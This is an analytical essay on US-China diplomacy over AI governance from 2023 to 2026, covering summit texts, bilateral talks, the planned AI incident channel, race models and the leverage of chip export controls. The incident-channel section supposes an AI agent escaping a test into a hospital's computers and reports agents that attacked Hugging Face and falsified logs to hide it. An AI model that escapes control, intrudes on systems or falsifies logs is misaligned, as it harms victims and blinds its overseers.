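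In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is to summarise research without recommending policies, and neither body deals with military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, China voted in favour and the United States voted against.

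China has been more cautious about weapons. In December 2023 it abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States supported. The resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views.

The table compares the two countries' records on the main texts.

| Text | China | United States | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague (2023) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing |
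| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Signed | Signed | Nothing |
| UN resolutions of March and July 2024 | Supported | Supported | Nothing |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Did not sign | Signed | Nothing yet, but plans thresholds for severe risks |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul (2024) | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Asks for human control of nuclear decisions, without binding anyone |
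| Paris statement (2025) | Signed | Did not sign | Nothing |
| Military AI text, A Coruña (2026) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Nothing binding |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing |

On the scale of consent used earlier, every text that China signed is a declaration of shared aims. China did not join the two more specific texts from the 2024 summits. This might mean that it avoids more precise commitments, but two cases are too few to be sure, and American allies hosted both meetings and did much of the drafting. China has also expanded its AI cooperation outside the Western-led summits. Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at its own conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

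### Biden and Xi in 2024

Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side.

The two governments issued no joint statement. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. Both governments wanted to keep talking, but they held no second round under Biden.

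When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries would develop military AI prudently. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their published accounts of the meeting, so there is little doubt that China agreed to it.

The nuclear understanding rules out one specific use of AI, letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But it isn't a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command system to check compliance. It was easy to accept because neither government had any reason to want a machine to make that decision. China gave up very little, as it had when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power.

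### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The two governments then went more than two years without official talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved advanced systems. The gap ended after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had discussed AI constructively and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Guo said the two countries needed to work together both to develop AI and to govern it better.

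The first session took place four months later. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the talks, the first official ones of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. He held them the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, as part of wider trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

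Trade negotiators now run the AI talks, which diplomats and technology officials ran in 2024. An analysis from Fudan University describes this change as significant. It gives the practical reason that the trade teams already meet often, but predicts that the talks will turn more towards export controls as a result. If so, the same negotiators could in principle trade chips for a limit on AI. The governments have not announced any such bargain.

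Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi said their countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026). Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

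The meeting produced two agreements on AI, both about communication. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's announcement that a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI would meet again by November, and that a separate channel would handle AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence when it reported the next summit in November.

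### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

In a speech on 10 November, before the third meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging testing methods would be useful, but it wouldn't oblige either government to block a model that failed a test.

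Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump told the American broadcaster NBC afterwards that they had agreed guardrails on AI were good. The next day he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

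On the same day, Bessent described the understanding on military AI to the American channel CNBC in several ways that don't mean the same thing. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans had to be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but at another point he described the rule as covering only major military operations. The broad version would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while the narrow one might let a drone choose thousands of targets once a general had approved the operation.

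Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same problem, noting that the American government hasn't explained whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the operation as a whole. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) likewise finds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

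The Chinese account is much more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's view. The only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. It doesn't mention military AI or joint guardrails.

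Beijing's silence is weak evidence against Bessent's version. The Chinese government did publish the understanding on nuclear weapons in 2024, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) points out that Beijing's account also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, which both governments care about a great deal. Xi may have agreed to the military principle in conversation without wanting to announce it, or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound like a pledge.

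No published text settles the matter. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the military understanding. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that day, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, and the last repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war. The declaration doesn't mention AI, though it would have been an obvious place to repeat the 2024 understanding and add Russia to it.

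It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November, the deadline the White House had set. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor the Straits Times report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue. The two leaders discussed AI themselves, which could count as continuing the dialogue, but it wasn't the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected.

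The next table places the bilateral record on the scale of consent.

| Meeting | What it produced on AI | Whose account includes it | Degree of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on risks | Both | Talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both | A specific limit on one use, without inspection |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan for an AI dialogue | China's, and the talks followed in September | Talks |
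| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both for the channel | Talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | American only | A limit on one use if China confirms it, but too vague to check |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | American only | A promise of further talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Coordination on safety risks and human control | Chinese | A shared aim |

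None of these would prevent a Chinese company from training a larger model or require it to let anyone inspect its data centres.

### How would the incident channel work?

The channel could become the most practical of these agreements, but the two governments haven't said what would trigger it. Paul Triolo, interviewed by VOA, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce far fewer warnings than Triolo's.

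Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and gets into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company has to notice, work out that its own agent is responsible and tell the American government. Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to raise with Beijing and contact the right people there, who have to believe it was an accident. Any of these steps can fail. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, so a company may learn of an incident late or from the victim.

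The last step is the main reason to have a channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the two may look the same to the victim. A quick warning from Washington would give Beijing a reason to treat an intrusion as an accident, although a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

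Warning the other side could also mean revealing secrets. To help China stop an escaped agent, American officials might have to explain how it broke in, and Chinese hackers could use that information. Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff. He thinks it could stay useful when relations are bad, but that its survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

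### The United States hasn't agreed to limits either

At the APEC summit, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to be careful". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's appeal in Shenzhen for human control.

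Within two days he was promising joint guardrails with Xi. The two positions are compatible if he rejects rules written by the UN or a large group of countries but would accept a deal made only with Xi. A cap on training would still be hard to reconcile with these positions, because he told the summit that he wouldn't permit rules that destroy the technology's potential, and many in his government would probably say that a cap does that.

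The United States also declined to sign in Paris and A Coruña and voted against the UN panel's members. Since Trump returned to office, China has formally supported more international AI texts than the United States has. This is weak evidence of which country would accept a real limit, because none of those texts contains one. But it is misleading to describe China as the only country that hasn't agreed to limits. Amodei's legislation and MIRI's treaty both require an American government willing to restrict its own companies, and the current government is not willing to do so.

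This is also a problem for the view that chip controls can replace China's agreement, because Washington hasn't adopted a limit on AI for those controls to protect. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

American policy could change sooner than Trump's speech suggests. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections, but a bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so a pause is unlikely soon.

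### Are these declarations worth anything?

Sceptics think China gains from such meetings without giving anything up. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University says the Communist Party's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", and that it has succeeded. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says the Chinese have learned to fulfil promises step by step, so that they have something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher. Apart from soybeans, China has made only a fraction of the farm purchases it promised, even though food purchases are much easier to check than limits on AI.

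As sceptics say, none of the AI declarations required China to do anything it wasn't already willing to do. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the three-way declaration. Even so, China stayed out of the Seoul texts, the United States refused to sign the Paris one, and neither signed in A Coruña. They evidently expect even an unenforceable text to have some effect, perhaps because other countries will quote it back at them or because the next text will build on it.

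The better reply to the sceptics comes from the Cold War, when agreeing on ways to communicate in a crisis may have given the United States and the Soviet Union some practice in negotiating about dangers they shared. They set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. The first agreements limiting their missiles followed in May 1972.

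But the order of events doesn't prove that the channels led to the treaties. The missile talks had begun in 1969, two years before the agreement on accidents, and both countries could check missile numbers by satellite. Fear of nuclear war probably produced both the channels and the limits. The 1971 agreement specified which incidents required a warning, but the AI channel has no such rule yet.

The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined to take the American defence secretary's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The link has not led to arms control. China still refuses to negotiate nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It could make a similar argument about computing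 power, since it has less of that too.

An AI channel could still lead towards limits, unlike a telephone line between generals. To decide which incidents to report, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour by an AI system, and their companies would have to look for it and report it. Officials on both sides would then have some of the same evidence about how often systems escape control, which would make a specific limit easier to write. This would probably take years. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

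### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trade is the most urgent subject because their truce expires on 10 January 2027, and analysts expected them to leave any extension until Miami. As the two governments prepared for the summit, several American departments warned companies that China could seize their assets under new regulations if they complied with American sanctions or export controls, Sky News Arabia reports. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards.

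Chinese officials also resent the chip rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, argued in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington needs to take concrete steps to repair the damage. The US government is considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

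By early December neither government had published a draft of the joint guardrails. Shen expects only "stability and stability" in Miami, without great progress, and thinks that would be enough. Even a short joint text on AI could matter if it confirmed the military understanding in both governments' words or listed the incidents that each must report.

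## Does pressure push China towards agreement or towards a race?

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS filed its rule on rented chips, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. A week later it extended its suspension of a ban on selling several critical minerals to the United States, a ban it had first imposed in response to earlier chip controls. The threat fits the view of critics of chip denial, who think pressure makes China more determined to compete and less willing to accept limits on AI. Supporters can point to the extension, since they think pressure makes refusal more harmful to China and will eventually lead it to prefer a deal.

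### Why defensive steps look like threats

In a security dilemma, one country takes a step to protect itself, and another sees the step as a threat and answers in kind. Both end up less safe, even if neither wants a conflict. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. It arises because governments can't be sure of one another's intentions, and because many measures are equally useful for defence and attack.

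*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says a country is racing if its AI policy aims mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, before anyone else. Such a country would avoid slowing its own developers and would try to slow its competitors, for example by denying them chips. However, a government might deny its rival chips either because it wants to dominate AI or because it wants time to make AI safe.

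Amodei wants to slow American developers as well as China, so by this definition he isn't proposing a race. Beijing could tell the difference by checking whether Washington restricted American companies. So far Washington hasn't, and Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times. Beijing therefore has good reason to see the current controls as part of a race, whatever the officials who wrote them intended. The Cairo Review quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

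### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how rivalry affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

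A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each of the n teams chooses

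s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they are more hostile. They also take fewer when μ is small, because skill then counts for little compared with cutting corners. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams with μ = 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 |
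|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

With five teams, e = 1 and no information, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous in the first model. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses a later, more detailed model and finds that knowledge can also make the race safer, because rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart. When they learn that they are close, they cut corners on safety.

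In the model, chip denial can lower the risk of disaster by widening the leader's lead, or raise it by increasing the enmity between the teams, e. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If denial only widens the lead to 0.4, the chance falls to 20%. But if it also raises e to 1, the chance rises to 60%. The Institute for Progress is therefore right that a lead leaves room for safety, and the critics are right that hostility can use up that room. Nobody has measured enmity between the two countries, so we can't use the model to determine which effect is larger.

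The model also assumes that teams can't negotiate a limit and that the first powerful AI ends the race. An article in Lawfare disputes the second assumption. It argues that competition in AI has no finish line, and that rivals copy advances so quickly that racing ahead often speeds those rivals up. AI Impacts adds that people may be racing even when it isn't in their interest. If so, better information might be enough to slow them down.

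More pessimistically, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the disaster, players race however large the disaster would be. They race because holding back doesn't protect a country if its rival goes ahead and causes the same disaster. An agreement that both sides can check would change this, because each would then hold back only if the other did.

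### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, doubts that the two countries are in such a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks telling this story could make it come true. American companies warn of a Chinese victory, and Washington responds by restricting China and sparing the companies from regulation. Beijing may then decide that it has to race after all.

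*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a longer version of the argument. It points out that many people who promote the story gain from it through investment and looser rules, and says that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how technology companies spread the story through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the story in an essay against safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

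A commercial motive is a good reason to distrust these warnings, but it doesn't make them false. The argument's last step is its weakest, because there is little direct evidence that American talk of a race has changed China's plans for AGI. According to the Cairo Review in 2025, officials in Beijing knew the story but probably hadn't worked out what it implied.

### Is China racing for general AI?

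Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China wasn't racing to AGI. They said most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate. China's leaders hadn't made AGI a national target and mainly wanted businesses throughout the economy to use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a huge state effort like the Manhattan Project.

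There is some evidence that China is racing to build AGI. Its government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. In January 2025, Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for the AI industry as a whole, and Reuters reported soon afterwards that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was working towards superintelligence. This evidence shows that Beijing considers AI important and that at least one large Chinese company wants to build systems beyond AGI, but it doesn't show that reaching AGI first is the main aim of state policy.

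China's government probably wasn't racing in that strict sense in 2025. The evidence that it wasn't is weaker for late 2026, because Chinese models have come closer to the frontier and officials could have changed their minds without announcing it.

If Beijing doesn't much want AGI, it would give up little by accepting a limit aimed only at AGI, and it may need less pressure to agree than supporters of denial assume. Denial could even persuade Beijing that AGI is worth more than it had thought. If Beijing is already racing in secret, denial can't have started the race, though it could still intensify it. Even if the state has no plan for AGI, a Chinese company could break a cap on training by trying to make a better product than its competitors.

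### The leverage argument

Supporters of pressure expect Beijing to compare what it would get from an agreement with what it would get by refusing. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer American lead would increase American leverage in international negotiations. In 2024, Amodei hoped to isolate adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The Cairo Review quotes him and predicts "a rude awakening" for those who believe this.

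An example with invented numbers shows what the leverage argument requires. Suppose Beijing values developing AI freely, with all the chips it can buy, at 100. It values a limit that binds both countries at 80 if it can buy chips, and at 50 if Washington keeps denying them. It values refusing the limit at 60 if Washington denies it chips.

Without denial, Beijing prefers refusing a limit (100) to accepting one (80). Denial lowers the value of refusing to 60, so Beijing prefers a limit that brings relief (80). Pressure can therefore make an agreement attractive. But if Washington offers no relief, accepting is worth only 50, and Beijing still refuses.

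Beijing also has to believe the offer. Let p be the probability it gives to Washington delivering the relief and keeping to the deal. Beijing accepts if

p > (R − C) ÷ (B − C),

where R is the value of refusing under denial, B the value of accepting with relief, and C the value of accepting when the relief never comes. With the numbers above, p has to be more than a third.

| Situation | Refusing (R) | Accepting with relief (B) | Accepting without relief (C) | Trust needed (p) |
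|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 60 | 80 | 50 | 33% |
| Tighter denial | 56 | 80 | 46 | 29% |
| Denial after China's own chips improve | 70 | 80 | 55 | 60% |

Tighter denial gives China only a limited incentive to sign, because it hurts China almost as much if China signs and Washington breaks the deal as it does if China refuses. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 40% chance that Washington will keep the deal. Accepting is then worth 62 and refusing 60, so Beijing signs. If tighter denial lowers that trust to 25%, accepting is worth only 54.5 and refusing 56, so Beijing refuses. The new controls have made China worse off and an agreement less likely.

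Leverage also weakens with time, as the last row shows. Better Chinese chips make refusal less harmful to China, so Beijing needs more trust before it will sign. If its own chips raised the value of refusing above 80, no amount of trust would be enough.

The example leaves out pride and reputation. A government may reject a deal that would benefit it because it doesn't want to look as though it surrendered, or because it expects that giving in once would invite more pressure. Washington has to trust Beijing too, since delivered chips are hard to get back. The two sides could reduce this problem by trading in small steps, such as one shipment for one round of inspections, so that neither loses much if the other cheats.

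### Cooperation while Washington denies chips

Lizzi Lee describes the problem from Beijing's side: if Washington wants help with frontier safety but keeps denying China computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

An agreement made under pressure can resemble those that China and the United States have already reached with chip controls in force. In September they agreed on the channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described came three days after BIS filed its new rule. In the same interview, he said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China gives up little by warning Washington about a runaway AI agent or promising that people will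 decide on nuclear weapons, so it doesn't need chips in return.

Joint safety research should also be possible, but American policy hinders it. The Wire China notes that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, and that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. China launched its own counterpart to those institutes in February 2025. Washington could make such research easier without selling China any chips.

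A cap on training is different, because China would have to give up something it values. If the United States kept the controls after China had signed, China would be in the position worth 50 in the example, worse off than if it had refused. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating, which is compatible with the leverage argument. But the controls would give China a reason to agree only if agreeing could get them lifted or eased.

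### Chinese chip spending before and after October 2022

Chinese chip spending rose after the first broad controls, which supports the view that denial drives China towards self-reliance. China's third national chip investment fund, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan, compared with about 204 billion for the second in 2019. The industry association SEMI estimates that purchases of chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024.

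But the programme is much older than the controls. The government set up the first chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan. A year later, its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target of making 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. According to SEMI, equipment purchases more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, a faster rise than after 2022. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that the controls caused the spending.

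It doesn't refute the claim either. Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American parts in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, so American pressure had begun before the second fund. The later equipment figures include machines that Chinese companies bought early because they expected tighter rules, and machines bought by foreign companies with factories in China. Nobody knows how much China would have spent without the controls.

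The controls probably changed demand for Chinese chips more than they changed the government's plans. Beijing could pay for chip factories before 2022, but Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to put up with worse ones. Washington gave Huawei customers by limiting those companies' access to Nvidia's chips. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, said in June 2024 that American restrictions would only speed up the independent development of Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. He had an interest in saying so, since Beijing wants Washington to think the controls are futile.

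Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases is a bigger problem for the leverage argument, because it suggests that Chinese leaders value access to American chips less than their companies do. If relief raised the value of accepting a limit from 50 to only 70 rather than 80, Beijing would need 50% trust before signing instead of 33%. Access that Washington can revoke is also worth less than permanent access, and in 2025 Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it within a few months.

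Beijing might value chipmaking machines more, since a factory can keep using them after the supplier leaves. For the same reason, Washington would be reluctant to offer them. China has the least reason to rely on the relief that Washington can most easily take back.

### Minerals and countermeasures

China has answered American chokepoints with its own. When the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024, China's Commerce Ministry promised "necessary measures" the same day, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures* (2024). The next day it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Lee thinks each country wants to make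 sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

Not all of China's mineral controls are about chips. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Beijing restricted seven rare earths in April 2025 after Trump announced new tariffs, and widened the restrictions that October. Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan at the end of that month. China suspended several of its controls for a year, and Washington suspended its extension of the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese controls had helped pressure Washington to back down. China's mineral controls are therefore the clearest recent example of successful leverage, and both sides eased restrictions as part of the outcome.

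The truce didn't end the retaliation. Seth (2026) reports in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* that China put 10 American companies on its export control list in June and restricted 46 from government procurement. In August it tightened checks on exports of drone parts and announced several other measures. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) presents these as a response to American restrictions on goods from cotton to AI and chips, so it's unclear how much of the retaliation was about AI.

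After the November rule, the Commerce Ministry said it would act "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times. But it then extended the suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out that Beijing could have retaliated just by letting the suspension lapse. The extension is therefore good evidence of restraint. General licensing rules and the ban on sales to the American military stayed in force.

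Chinese experts describe this restraint as conditional. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry institute, called the extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). He also told The Straits Times that China had many options and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping "a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip controls went further.

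Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that Beijing wants to stop "this spiral of additional export controls", according to NDTV. Xi also has good reason to avoid trouble abroad before a party congress in 2027. But the extension doesn't show that pressure makes China more willing to accept a limit on AI, because Beijing was protecting a trade truce and Washington hadn't offered chips in exchange for such a limit. The mineral bans don't show that pressure makes China race either, because they hurt American manufacturers without giving Chinese labs more computing power.

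### Would China believe an American offer?

Each government accuses the other of breaking the Busan truce. Bessent told Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 6 November that China must immediately keep its promises on rare earths and farm purchases, according to *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月 鎵、鍺、銻及石墨等兩用物項至明年1月27日* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet UDN. UDN also cites a think tank's claim that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States fell by 75% in the year after the truce, but doesn't explain how the think tank got the figure. China's Commerce Ministry said the new chip rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi.

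American politics makes an offer harder to believe. In the week after BIS filed the rule, Trump helped Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of chip controls, return as head of Nvidia. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has also suggested letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer models have overtaken them. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump was less able to keep his promises after losing the midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter controls.

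The AI OVERWATCH Act would make this problem worse for negotiators. It would write the chip restrictions into law, making them harder for a president to abandon. That might increase the pressure on China, but it would also make it harder to promise relief. Congress could avoid this by including conditions for ending the restrictions, such as China accepting a cap and inspections.

### China's bomb after the Soviet withdrawal

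Critics of denial can point to China's nuclear weapons. Mao's government decided to build them in 1955, and in 1957 the Soviet Union promised to help and to supply a sample bomb. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to hand over the bomb, citing its test-ban talks with the United States and Britain, and in 1960 it withdrew its experts from China. Chinese scientists continued the project alone, code-named 596 after the year and month of the refusal, and tested a bomb in October 1964.

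Denial didn't make China accept limits either. China refused to sign the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, calling it an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It carried out such tests until 1980.

This history has the same counterfactual problem as the chip programme. China had started work on the bomb four years before Moscow's refusal, mainly out of fear of American nuclear weapons. The refusal may have delayed the bomb, and it may also have made the scientists more determined, but we can't know how they would have progressed if the Soviet experts had stayed.

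The technologies are also very different. The Soviet Union had already given China a great deal of training and equipment, including for enriching uranium, and China needed only a few working bombs to become a nuclear power. An AI developer needs large numbers of chips and has to keep replacing them to stay near the frontier. Denial can therefore hold China back for longer in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. But Moscow never offered to resume its help if China accepted a limit, so we can learn little from this case about how China would respond to denial combined with an offer of relief.

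### Trade bans and funding under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined pressure with relief. Its members agreed to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

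China and India still stayed out, because they thought rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the alternatives. In 1990 the members created a fund to help developing countries switch, with $160 million for the first three years and a promise to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the funding mattered, although the trade bans were also about to get stricter.

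Supporters of chip denial can fairly cite this as a case in which pressure led China to agree. But the members also restricted themselves, so a country that joined accepted a rule its rivals were already following. American chip controls don't yet enforce any limit on American companies. The ozone chemicals also had little strategic value and companies were already developing substitutes, whereas no substitute gives a government the military and economic advantages it hopes to get from advanced AI.

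Cheating was also easier to detect, because outsiders could sample the air for banned chemicals, which they can't do for a training run. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

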